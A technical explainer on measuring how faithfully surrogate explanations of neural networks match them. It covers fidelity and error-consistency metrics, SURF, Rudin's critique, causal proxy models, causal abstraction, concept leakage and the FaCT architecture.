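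| Network | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | |
| Proxy A | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Proxy B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

From proxy B, a reader would conclude that the network almost took the pedestrian for a road sign. In fact, the close alternative was a cyclist. The last column is

distance = ½ Σₖ |fₖ(x) − pₖ(x)|

where fₖ and pₖ are the probabilities that the network and the proxy give to class k. It is the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two outputs identical, so it ranges from 0 to 1. *ExplainReduce* (2025), a method that builds a global explanation from many local ones, uses a related measure, the squared Hellinger distance, ½ Σₖ (√fₖ − √pₖ)². It gives about 0.001 for proxy A and 0.18 for proxy B.

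When a network is very confident, the order of the less likely classes hardly affects the distance between its probabilities and the proxy's. If the network gives "pedestrian" 0.99, for example, the other classes share only 0.01. An engineer can instead compare the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, by averaging the absolute differences over all classes. Logits have no fixed scale, though, so a difference of 2 may be large for one network and small for another.

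Some networks output a number, such as a price, instead of a class. The usual measure for these is the explained variance:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the network's average output, and the sums run over the test inputs xᵢ. A perfect match scores 1, a proxy that always predicts f̄ scores 0, and a proxy with a larger squared error than that scores below 0. For the same error, R² is higher when the network's outputs vary more. If the proxy's root-mean-square error is 1, R² is 0.99 when the outputs have a standard deviation of 10, but 0.75 when the standard deviation is 2.

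### What a rule would score without knowing the network

The Picasso rules that Rabold and colleagues learned agreed with their three networks on 99.05 to 99.75 percent of images. Someone who knew how the images were made could write a rule for the task without ever seeing the networks. That rule would agree with a network exactly when the network is right, so its fidelity would equal the network's accuracy.

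All three networks were more than 99 percent accurate on the 1,998 test images, so each made at most 19 errors. The task-only rule would therefore agree with each network on at least 1,979 images, or 99.05 percent. AlexNet's learned rule agreed with AlexNet on exactly 1,979 images, so it matched the network no better than the true labels did, and possibly worse. The rules for VGG16 and ResNeXt-50 disagreed with their networks on eight and five images. They may or may not have beaten this baseline, because Rabold and colleagues don't give the exact number of errors each network made.

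The same problem affects proxies that make a few errors. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a study of compressed language models, proves that the share of inputs two models both get right is at least the sum of their accuracies minus 1. So two models that are each 99 percent accurate must agree on at least 98 percent of inputs, however differently they work.

Ordinary kappa doesn't solve this. Half of the Picasso images are normal faces, so chance agreement is about 0.5, and VGG16's rule still gets a kappa of 0.99. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected from class frequencies, but a task-only rule also uses information about which class each image belongs to.

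Error consistency corrects for accuracy instead. It applies the kappa formula to whether each answer is right or wrong. As *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for vision models, explains, the expected agreement comes from two independent models with the observed accuracies:

E = a_f a_p + (1 − a_f)(1 − a_p)

The accuracies of the network and the proxy are a_f and a_p, and A is now the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. Suppose VGG16 had made exactly ten errors. Its learned rule's eight disagreements would then be compatible with very different rules, including the last three in this table:

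| Rule | Network errors it repeats | Errors of its own | Fidelity | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0 of 10 | 0 | 99.50% | 0 |
| Rule 1 | 2 of 10 | 0 | 99.60% | 0.33 |
| Rule 2 | 6 of 10 | 4 | 99.60% | 0.60 |
| Rule 3 | 10 of 10 | 8 | 99.60% | 0.71 |

Someone looking for the causes of VGG16's mistakes would learn much more from rule 3 than from rule 1, although their fidelity is identical.

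*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, also notes that overlap in correct answers mostly reflects accuracy. Error consistency shows the differences that remain. In LAION-C's experiments, error consistency values for models and people were between 0.15 and 0.45.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that error consistency is undefined when both models are perfect and always 0 when exactly one is. The measure also can't be high when the two models' accuracies are far apart, and it is unstable when there are few errors. For example, if rule 2 repeated one more of the network's errors and made one fewer of its own, its score would rise from 0.60 to 0.70.

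Another correction, which the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes as min-max-normalised disagreement, compares the observed disagreement with the smallest and largest amounts that the two models' error rates allow. It suits proxies less well, because a proxy can get a perfect score while missing most of what is peculiar to the network. Rule 1 would do so, since it disagrees with the network eight times, the fewest possible for two models with ten and two errors.

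With more than two classes, error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. If the network classifies a car as a truck and the proxy classifies it as a ship, the proxy hasn't reproduced the network's mistake, but the two still count as agreeing. The share of the network's errors for which the proxy gives the same wrong label is a simpler measure that avoids this problem.

### Testing the measures themselves

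Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, found that each new unsupervised concept method came with a new measure of fidelity and that nobody had compared the measures with each other.

Several developers had used deletion tests, in which they removed the concepts that an explanation ranked as most important and took a large drop in the network's performance as a sign that the explanation was good. Finzel and colleagues did this in CoReX by masking filters. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete exactly one concept. Painting a region grey or setting an activation to zero may leave part of the concept in place or damage other concepts.

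Another objection is that the altered input or activations may be unlike anything the network normally handles. The network can behave unpredictably in such cases, so a drop in performance may be weak evidence of how it treats real images. Slack and colleagues (2020) exploited this by changing a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs so that explanation methods failed to detect its reliance on undesirable features for natural inputs.

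Two earlier measures do compare outputs, but Kumar and Ahuja consider the proxies behind them too complex. ICE's measure rebuilds the network's activations from the concept values and passes them through the network's final layer. The measure from ConceptSHAP, the method that introduced completeness, trains an extra two-layer network with about a million weights to rebuild the activations. A person reading the explanation sees only the concepts and a number for the importance of each, and can't carry out these calculations. Neither measure uses the importances, so they could be completely wrong without affecting the score.

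Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), calculates the score for each class k directly from what the reader sees:

zₖ(x) = Σⱼ αₖⱼ cₖⱼ(x)

Here cₖⱼ(x) is the value of the class's j-th concept in image x, and αₖⱼ is that concept's importance. If a truck explanation has two concepts with importances of 3 and 1, and their values in an image are 2 and 4, the truck score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. SURF then compares these scores with the network's, both as logits and as probabilities, using the same distance measure as in the pedestrian example.

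Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 that classifies everyday objects into 101 categories. Its final layer is a weighted sum, so the layer's weights provide a perfect explanation. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concepts as well. A sound measure should give a worse score at each step.

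| Explanation | Agreement, ICE's measure | Agreement, ConceptSHAP's measure | Agreement, SURF | Distance, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

Only SURF gave the expected results. ICE's measure gave random importances the maximum score, and ConceptSHAP's measure scored the random concepts far above the perfect ones. The ConceptSHAP result probably depends on how the extra network was trained, because a second training method gave about 6 percent in all three cases.

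The middle row also shows that a proxy can choose the same labels as its network and still match it poorly. With random importances, the proxy chose the network's label for 97.5 percent of images, but its probabilities were almost as far from the network's as they were with random concepts. Small importances probably shrank all the scores, so the network's choice still came first, but with a probability barely above the rest. An engineer could fix this lack of confidence by multiplying every score by one constant, but that wouldn't correct the order of the classes, which was also wrong. The proxy's rank correlation with the network, which is 1 for identical orders, was only 0.13.

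### How existing concept methods scored

Kumar and Ahuja then measured seven existing methods, with five concepts per class. Four were ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and sparse autoencoders. The other three were CDISCO, which uses a different matrix factorisation, and MCD and HU-MCD, which represent a concept by several directions in activation space instead of one. Each cell gives label agreement, then distance.

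| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG11 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2%, 0.932 | 0.4%, 0.936 | 1.5%, 0.847 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3%, 0.882 | 1.1%, 0.884 | 9.7%, 0.754 |
| CRAFT | 90.6%, 0.878 | 51.0%, 0.844 | 8.4%, 0.652 |
| ICE | 98.9%, 0.628 | 93.7%, 0.616 | 50.3%, 0.595 |
| MCD | 99.4%, 0.426 | 83.3%, 0.738 | 89.1%, 0.327 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7%, 0.384 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2%, 0.195 | 62.4%, 0.567 | 72.0%, 0.226 |

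ICE and the sparse autoencoder had almost the same label agreement on ResNet-50, but ICE's distance was more than three times as large. On VGG11, ICE matched the network's label much more often than the autoencoder did, but still had the larger distance. Someone who saw only one measure could easily choose the wrong method.

For a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO. The network's own estimates differed from the true ages by 5.14 years on average.

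Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. There is no agreed threshold for faithfulness, but even the best result on ResNet-50 leaves about a fifth of the probability in the wrong classes. One cause, they suggest, is that most of the methods derive a class's concepts only from images of that class. The truck concepts, for example, must also give a suitably low truck score to a photograph of a cat, which is unlike any image they were derived from. Another suggested cause is that ICE, MCD and HU-MCD put whatever their concepts don't capture into a remainder that people can't interpret and an explanation can't show.

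These results cover only the network's final layer, where a weighted sum can be a perfect proxy. SURF doesn't apply to concepts from earlier layers, such as those behind the Picasso rules. Kumar and Ahuja also took their test images from the same data sets as the training images, so the scores don't measure how well the methods match a network on unfamiliar or deliberately altered images.

### When a close match misses the network's advantage

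Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested how much a close match reveals about why a network predicts well. The study used linear proxies for networks that output a number. It calls the R² between the network f and its best linear proxy g the linearity score:

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here, E is the average over the inputs, and Var is the variance of the network's outputs. A score near 1 means a weighted sum of the inputs reproduces the network's outputs almost perfectly. In a test on the artificial function x · sin(x), which no straight line fits, the network learned the function well and the linearity score was −0.01, as expected.

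On data about medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92. Measured against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, an ordinary linear model fitted to the data had 0.78, and the proxy had 0.67. A proxy meant to explain a network should be judged by how closely it matches the network, so its lower accuracy isn't a failure in itself. It is more worrying that the 8 percent of the network's variance the proxy misses may include what made the network more accurate than the ordinary linear model. That advantage was 9 percent of the variance in the true costs, and it probably came from curves and interactions that a linear proxy can't reproduce.

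Surprisingly, the proxy did much worse than the other linear model. If the network's errors were unrelated to the inputs, fitting a line to its outputs or to the true costs would give nearly the same result on a large sample. The gap suggests that the network made systematic errors and the proxy reproduced them, although differences in how the models were fitted could also contribute.

Eshbaugh also tested proxies on shifted inputs. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using the middle 80 percent of the income range, then also tested it on the lowest and highest tenths. The errors below are root-mean-square errors against the true prices.

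| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Proxy's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The match between proxy and network collapsed in the lowest group. Eshbaugh attributes this to the network behaving less linearly there, but R² also falls when outputs vary less, which may be part of the reason. In the highest group, the network's error rose sharply and the proxy became the more accurate of the two, but the match between them stayed the same. The fidelity score therefore did not show that the network had become unreliable.

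### Reported scores beside the network's accuracy

A network's accuracy is the fidelity that perfect knowledge of the task would achieve, so it belongs next to every fidelity score. When there are only two classes, the published figures even reveal how many of the network's errors the proxy repeats. If the network is wrong on a share e_f of the inputs, the proxy on e_p, and they disagree on d, then both are wrong on

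(e_f + e_p − d) / 2

On the promoter task, Trepan's tree and the network were both wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2 = 3.75 percent of the inputs. The network was wrong on 9.4 percent, so the tree repeated about 40 percent of the network's errors. The last column of this table contains the same calculation for Trepan's other tasks.

| Task and proxy | Network's accuracy | Fidelity | Network errors repeated |
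|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, Trepan | 84.5% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Voting, Trepan | 92.2% | 95.9% | 83% |
| Protein coding, Trepan | 94.1% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Promoters, Trepan | 90.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Picasso, rules for VGG16 | over 99% | 99.60% | unknown |
| Picasso, rules for ResNeXt-50 | over 99% | 99.75% | unknown |
| Picasso, rules for AlexNet | over 99% | 99.05% | unknown |
| 200 bird species, CME | 82.7% | 74.4% | unknown |
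| 101 object classes, sparse autoencoder | 95.6% | 99.2% | at least 82% |
| Insurance costs, linear proxy | R² 0.87 | R² 0.92 | not applicable |

The trees for heart disease and protein coding had similar fidelity, at 94.1 and 92.4 percent, but they differed in how well they reproduced their networks' errors. The heart disease tree's fidelity was almost ten points above its network's accuracy, and it reproduced nearly all of the network's errors. The protein coding tree's fidelity was below its network's accuracy, and it failed to reproduce two in five of its network's errors. The heart disease network gave the more informative test because it was less accurate and so made more errors for the tree to reproduce.

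The sparse autoencoder also reproduces most of the network's errors. It disagreed with the network on only 0.8 percent of images, and the network was wrong on 4.4 percent, so it must have given the same wrong answer for at least 82 percent of those errors. But it starts from the network's last layer of activations, when the network has already done most of the work of classifying the image.

The comparison is strict for bird species classification, because no known short rule identifies all 200 species perfectly. A fairer baseline is a readable model that uses the same concepts but is fitted to the true labels instead of the network's answers. Kazhdan and colleagues' concept bottleneck model is similar to this baseline, and its fidelity was three points higher than the proxy's.

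### Shifted inputs and planted rules

Repeating a network's errors is good evidence only if there are enough errors to count. An inspector can create more disagreement between the network and the task by changing the test images. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) argues that high fidelity on the original data may be insufficient and proposes fitting the proxy for the worst case among a set of shifted distributions Q:

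choose p to minimise max over D in Q of P_D(p(x) ≠ f(x))

P_D is the probability of a disagreement when the inputs come from distribution D. If a proxy disagrees with its network on 2 percent of daytime images and 30 percent of night-time images, its worst-case disagreement is 30 percent, even if the test set contains hardly any night-time images. The choice of Q matters because a proxy that matches its network under one kind of shift may not match it under another.

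Planting a known wrong rule in a network is an even more direct test. Suppose someone trained a network on Picasso images to answer "face" whenever the nose is above the mouth, regardless of where the eyes are. Four of the 11 scrambled arrangements meet this condition. If the scrambled images were divided evenly among the arrangements, a correct description of a face would agree with the network on all the normal images but only 7 in 11 of the scrambled ones, for 82 percent agreement overall. A proxy that found the planted rule would score close to 100 percent, so fidelity would distinguish the two.

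Rabold and colleagues didn't run any of these tests, but a few other studies have come close. Azzolin and colleagues' formula for random graphs reproduced their network's mistake on graphs with all three shapes, which a rule that captured only the task would not do. Kim and colleagues' networks with misleading captions had a known shortcut, but they tested concept vectors, not a complete proxy. One of Ghosh and colleagues' formulas included the background that their bird classifier relied on, which is encouraging, but a single formula doesn't show how faithfully a proxy follows the shortcut across all images.

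### Fidelity and size

A proxy can nearly always gain fidelity by growing, up to the point where it memorises its examples. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, describe the choice as a single objective with one term for fidelity and one for simplicity. With label disagreement as the first term, it becomes

minimise (1 − fidelity) + λ × size

Size can mean the depth of a tree, the number of rules or the number of concepts used. The constant λ, which is unrelated to the linearity score, sets how much disagreement a reader will accept in return for a smaller proxy. This table applies three values of λ to three hypothetical trees, with size measured by the number of leaves. The lowest total in each column indicates the preferred tree.

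| Tree | Fidelity | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.002 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 leaves | 90% | 0.1005 | 0.110 | 0.150 |
| 20 leaves | 96% | 0.0420 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| 100 leaves | 97% | 0.0400 | 0.230 | 1.030 |

Each tree is preferred at one value of λ. The right λ depends on whether someone wants an overview to read in a minute or a detailed description to search by computer, and the data can't settle that. For the same reason, a fidelity score means little without the size of the proxy that achieved it. A graph of fidelity against size would let readers choose the balance they need.

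A proxy's size should include every calculation between the concepts and the output. In Kumar and Ahuja's test with one concept per class, SURF needed about 200 arithmetic operations for these calculations, compared with 614,000 for ICE's measure and 205 million for ConceptSHAP's. All three start from the same short list of concepts, so counting only the concepts would make them look equally simple.

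Using more concepts doesn't always help. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number, CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE barely improved or became worse on at least one measure. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains soon levelled off. Kumar and Ahuja suggest using the number of concepts at which the gains level off, instead of the arbitrary defaults of 10 or 25 in earlier work.

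## Does a proxy that gives the same answers use the same reasons?

A proxy can match its network on every image in a test set and still reach its answers for different reasons. In the earlier example, the network recognises cars by their number plates, while its proxy looks for wheels. If every object in the engineer's photographs has both parts or neither, the network and proxy will give the same answer for every photograph.

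| Number plate | Wheels | In the photographs? | Network (looks for plates) | Proxy (looks for wheels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | car | car |
| no | no | yes | no car | no car |
| yes | no | no | car | no car |
| no | yes | no | no car | car |

The proxy's fidelity on the photographs is 100 percent, but the rules "plate", "wheels", "plate and wheels" and "plate or wheels" would all get that score. More photographs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. The engineer has to change one concept alone, for example by covering the plate. The network's answer then changes to "no car", while the proxy's stays the same. An inspector who trusted the proxy would not suspect that the network misses cars with muddy plates.

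Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a proxy uses the same reasons as the network to produce its answers. Researchers disagree about how mechanistically faithful an explanation must be to be useful.

### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, claims that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful to what the original model computes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. A separate, simpler explanation must therefore misrepresent the original for some inputs. Even 90 percent agreement means one explanation in ten is wrong. Rudin concludes that people can't trust such explanations and should use readable models for high-stakes decisions.

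"Must be wrong" is too strong as a claim about outputs, because some proxies give the same output as the original model on every input in a stated domain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* distinguishes such equality from agreement on a sample, and Vidal and Schiffer's algorithm achieves this equality for collections of decision trees. If a small proxy did the same for a deep network, Rudin's advice would still make sense, because the network's owners could use the proxy instead.

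The 90 percent figure is also less of a problem than it seems, because anyone with both models can run them on the same image and ignore the proxy's explanation if their answers differ. This check doesn't help when the answers agree but the reasons differ, which is the subject of Rudin's stronger argument.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race as well as age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

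A small example shows why the nonlinearity matters. Suppose a risk model scores people under 25 as 1 and everyone else as 0. The model does not use a person's group, which is coded 0 or 1.

| Age | Group | Model's score | Linear proxy, 1.5 − 0.05 × age + 0.5 × group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy matches the model perfectly, yet it gives the group a weight of 0.5. A straight line in age can't drop between 20 and 30 and then stay flat, so the fit uses the group to make up the difference. If the 30-year-old belonged to group 1, the model's score would still be 0, but the proxy's would rise to 0.5. The proxy relies partly on the group even though the right input, age, was available. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

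### Can a false model still give understanding?

Sullivan (2024) answers Rudin in *SIDEs* by pointing out that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists often use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions. For instance, the ideal gas model behind Boyle's law assumes infinitely small molecules that never collide.

Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, asks whether very simple proxies, such as short rule lists and small trees, are idealisations of this kind. Philosophers distinguish two main types, and Páez argues that proxies fit neither. Galilean idealisations simplify a problem that is currently too hard to solve, and scientists hope to put the missing detail back later. Putting all the detail back into a proxy would only produce the original network. Aristotelian idealisations keep the few factors that truly cause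 a phenomenon and drop the rest. But the same network can have many equally accurate proxies that use different features, and these can't all be the true factors.

Páez instead regards proxies as tools whose value depends on what people can do with them. On this view, someone understands a model if they can use it successfully and correctly answer "what if" questions about it. A proxy has to approximate the model reasonably well, and user studies have to confirm that people can understand it. Páez accepts that the proxy and the model may not use the same features.

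A proxy can meet those two requirements and still give wrong answers to "what if" questions. Páez's main example is a small tree that reproduces a larger model's assessments of diabetes risk. The tree includes cholesterol and tobacco use, and Páez suggests that patients could use it to see which changes in their habits would lower their assessed risk. But suppose the larger model relied on a medicine that doctors often prescribe to smokers, and the tree used tobacco in its place. The two would agree on most medical records, and people in a user study might find the tree clear. But if a patient quit smoking and kept taking the medicine, the larger model would still rate them as high-risk, even though the tree implied that quitting would lower their rating.

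The defence of idealised models therefore works only for some users. A doctor who wants a rough idea of which patients the model puts in the high-risk group needs only a proxy that agrees well with the model on typical patients. A patient deciding what to change needs a proxy that responds to changes as the model does. Páez also expects proxies to help examiners, who want to know whether a model uses unlawful criteria. This use is the most demanding, because a proxy that replaces a feature the model uses with a correlated one could make a lawful model look unlawful or an unlawful model look lawful.

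### Changing one concept at a time

An intervention changes one concept and leaves everything else as it was. If x′ is the changed version of an input x, an engineer can compare how the network f and the proxy p respond:

network's response = f(x′) − f(x)

proxy's response = p(x′) − p(x)

The engineer can make the change in the input, for example by painting over a number plate, or in the activations, by moving them along a concept vector or copying some from another image. Kumar and Ahuja's objections to deletion tests apply to both methods. The change may affect other concepts or give the network something it never normally handles.

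The proxy's response also depends on how the engineer calculates it. Suppose the wheel detector partly responds to number plates, so that covering the plate switches the detector off. If the engineer runs the whole proxy on the edited image, its answer changes to "no car", as the network's does, so the proxy seems to pass the test. But a person reading the rule "car if wheels" would have predicted no change, because the wheels are still there. To test what readers will infer, the engineer should put the correct concept values directly into the readable rule. A full test needs both calculations and a comparison with the network. CoReX's masking test measured how changes to the activations affected the network, but not whether the rules predicted the effect.

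### Training a proxy on changed inputs

In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used interventions to train proxies as well as to test them. A causal proxy model learns to match the original network's output on an ordinary text and to predict how that output would change if one concept in the text were different. Training a proxy only to match outputs on ordinary texts leaves out the second task. Causal proxy models are neural networks that start as copies of the original, so they are just as hard to interpret.

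The data came from CEBaB, a benchmark built from 2,299 restaurant reviews. People edited the reviews to change one concept at a time, such as turning praise for the service into criticism, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five people labelled four concepts in each text (food, service, noise and ambiance) as positive, negative or unknown, and rated the whole text from one to five stars. The networks under study predicted this rating.

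An edited review only approximates what the same customer would have written after a different evening, which nobody can observe. Wu and colleagues also tried an approximation that needs no editing, pairing each review with another whose labels differed in only one concept. This gave 74,574 training pairs, compared with 19,684 from human edits.

Training on a pair x and x′ works as follows:

1. Run the original network N on both texts and record its outputs.
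2. Give the proxy P the text x and train it to reproduce N(x).
3. Give P the same text x with information about the change, such as "service becomes negative", and train it to reproduce N(x′).

The proxy never receives x′ itself. With D as a measure of the difference between two outputs, the loss for the simpler version is

loss = D(N(x), P(x)) + 3 × D(N(x′), P(x, change))

In this version, P receives the information as a special symbol at the end of the text. The other version reserves a group of activations for each concept. To make the service negative, it runs P on any other review with negative service and replaces the service activations for x with the ones from that run. P gets information about the change only through these activations, so training pushes P to store the information it needs about service there.

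The test compares the actual change in the network's output with the predicted change. Suppose a network gives the five star ratings the probabilities (0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for a review and (0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0) after an edit. The actual change is (0.1, 0.5, 0.2, −0.2, −0.6). A proxy that predicted no change would have an error of

√(0.1² + 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.84

This table gives average errors on the test pairs when training used human edits. The causal proxy is the version with reserved activations. The concept model is a readable proxy. A separate network predicts the four concepts from the text, and logistic regression uses them to predict the original network's output.

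| Original network | Concept model | Untrained copy of the network | Causal proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| LSTM | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.54 |

The untrained copy has a fidelity of 100 percent on ordinary reviews because it is the same network. It still predicts the effects of changes badly, because nothing has made the activations labelled "service" represent service. Even perfect agreement in outputs doesn't show that a model's internal parts are labelled correctly.

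The concept model's poor results matter more for readable proxies. Its error was close to that of the untrained copy for every network. Adding the edited reviews to its training data hardly helped, reducing the error for BERT from 0.74 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues conclude that the causal proxies did better because they were trained explicitly on the effects of changes, not because they had more data. This is plausible, and their ablation supports it. When they removed this part of the loss, the LSTM proxy predicted ratings just as well, but its error rose from 0.54 to 0.73. However, the concept model was also much simpler. Four concepts with three values each can't represent how harshly a customer criticised the waiter, so some of its error may come from the short list of concepts.

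The quality of the edits also affected the error. For BERT, the version with the special symbol had an error of 0.45 after training on human edits but 0.63 after training on paired reviews. The test pairs were also human edits, which may have favoured proxies trained on the same kind of change.

Wu and colleagues also tested a method without a causal proxy. They asked the language model GPT-3 to edit each review and ran the original network on the result. The errors for RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the LSTM were 0.48, 0.43 and 0.49, close to those of the causal proxies and lower for the LSTM. Today's language models would probably write better edits than GPT-3. When an inspector can easily edit inputs and run the network on them, doing so is often the simplest way to answer one "what if" question. A readable proxy would still be useful for summarising many such answers.

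### When a simpler model has the right structure

Causal abstraction gives a precise meaning to the idea that a simple model and a network work in the same way. Wu and colleagues build on earlier work on it by Geiger and colleagues. For a concept-based proxy, it requires each concept i to correspond to a group of activations Hᵢ in the network. An engineer takes two inputs, x and s, and makes the same swap in both models:

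- In the proxy, replace the value of concept i for x with its value for s.
- In the network, process x but replace the activations Hᵢ with the ones the network computes for s.

If the two models give the same answer after every such swap, the proxy is a causal abstraction of the network for those concepts and inputs.

The car proxy fails this test, even though it agrees with the network on every photograph. Suppose x is a car with plates and wheels, s is an object with neither, and the network stores the two concepts in separate groups of activations. Swapping the wheel value changes the proxy's answer to "no car" but doesn't change the network's. Swapping the plate value changes the network's answer to "no car" but doesn't change the proxy's.

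This definition also weakens Rudin's claim that a completely faithful explanation would have to equal the original. A causal abstraction can leave out thousands of steps inside the network without being wrong, as long as it gives the right result whenever someone changes a concept it includes. Many deep networks, however, may have no small abstraction in terms of familiar concepts.

Passing swap tests is weaker evidence than the definition suggests, because an engineer can test only some inputs and has to choose which activations to group. Wu and colleagues' result is weaker still in one respect, because they trained the proxy's reserved activations to behave like concepts but didn't look for matching activations in the original network. Their proxies predict how the original responds to edited reviews without locating the part of it that represents service.

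Even the causal proxies did not separate concepts perfectly. Wu and colleagues traced which words in one review affected the predicted rating through the service activations. "Friendly" and "waiter" had a strong positive effect, as expected, but so did "delicious", which describes the food.

### When a concept value carries extra information

Concept leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes. A readable model can use this extra information to match its network more closely, but the reader then misunderstands the model's rule.

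Suppose a network sorts equal numbers of photographs into cars, trucks and boats. A wheel detector responds a little more strongly to car wheels than to truck wheels:

| Object | Wheels? | Detector's value | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | yes | 0.9 | car |
| truck | yes | 0.7 | truck |
| boat | no | 0.1 | boat |

A tree can match every answer using this one value. It chooses "car" above 0.8, "truck" between 0.4 and 0.8, and "boat" below 0.4. The value separates cars from trucks because it also carries some other difference between them, perhaps their height, but a reader of the tree would conclude that the network separates them by how clearly their wheels show. If the engineer rounds the values to 1 and 0, cars and trucks look identical. No tree can then match more than two thirds of the answers, so the first tree's fidelity above that level came from leakage.

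Rounding exposes the problem here but doesn't always remove it. A yes-or-no detector can still leak class information if its mistakes depend on the class. For example, it might miss wheels on most trucks but find them on nearly every car, and the tree could use "no wheels" as a sign of a truck. Replacing the detector's outputs with hand-made labels would reveal this, because the labels mark wheels on both vehicles. But a drop in fidelity after the replacement doesn't prove leakage, since the tree may have adapted to harmless detector errors. Fitting a new tree to the hand-made labels separates the two cases better.

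Leakage also leads to wrong predictions about interventions. Raising the wheel value from 0.7 to 0.9 changes the proxy's answer from truck to car, but making a real truck's wheels clearer probably wouldn't change the network's answer.

Training the concepts and the proxy together increases the risk, because the fidelity loss falls when concept values carry any information that helps predict the network's answer. Training detectors separately on labelled examples removes this pressure, but their scores can still leak information by accident. The same concern applies to networks that are readable by design. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies to support its statement that concept bottleneck models often give unfaithful explanations.

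### Building the concepts into the network

FaCT is an image classifier that computes its answers from its own concepts, so there is no separate proxy that could use different reasons. One of its two components is a sparse autoencoder. The network's upper layers receive only the activations that the autoencoder rebuilds from its concept values, so anything the concepts fail to capture can't affect the answer. Replacement models apply a related idea to language models.

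The other component is an unusual type of layer called B-cos. A unit in such a layer has a weight vector w of length 1 and computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B − 1)

where cos(w, x) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, and B is a fixed number. For any given input, the cosine factor is just a number that rescales the weights. The unit's output is therefore an exact weighted sum of its inputs, with nothing left over. This remains true when many layers follow one another, so FaCT can divide a class score exactly among its concepts. In one picture of a school bus, the concept "yellow" contributed 4.3 percent of the score for that class. The same calculation divides a concept's value among the pixels.

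Parchami-Araghi and colleagues added autoencoders with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts to B-cos networks that others had trained on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by less than 3 percent compared with the original B-cos networks. This comparison does not include any accuracy lost by choosing a B-cos network over a standard one. Running the network on 50,000 images took 108 to 112 seconds, up from 104.

The FaCT paper tested the contributions by removing concepts one at a time, starting with the largest contribution, and measuring how quickly the class score fell. The score fell faster than when the same concepts were removed in the order given by approximate importance measures from earlier work. In earlier layers, much of the drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image, but FaCT's ranking still did better when those concepts were left in place.

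However, an exact division of the score doesn't show what would happen without a concept. Suppose a unit has B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and two concept values, x = (3, 4). The cosine is 1, so the output is 5, with 1.8 coming from the first concept and 3.2 from the second. Without the first concept, the input is (0, 4) and the cosine falls to 0.8, which makes the output 3.2 × 0.8 = 2.56. The output drops by 2.44, not by the first concept's contribution of 1.8, because removing that concept also changes the weight on the other. FaCT's contributions describe the calculation correctly, but a reader still has to run the network again to answer a "what if" question.

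FaCT's concepts aren't always easy to name either. In one study, 38 volunteers rated them far more interpretable than the B-cos networks' individual channels, but gave some concepts low scores. The volunteers rated how clear each concept seemed and didn't have to predict the network's behaviour. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic method to name the concepts in a picture of basketball players, it labelled a concept for limbs "flexible".

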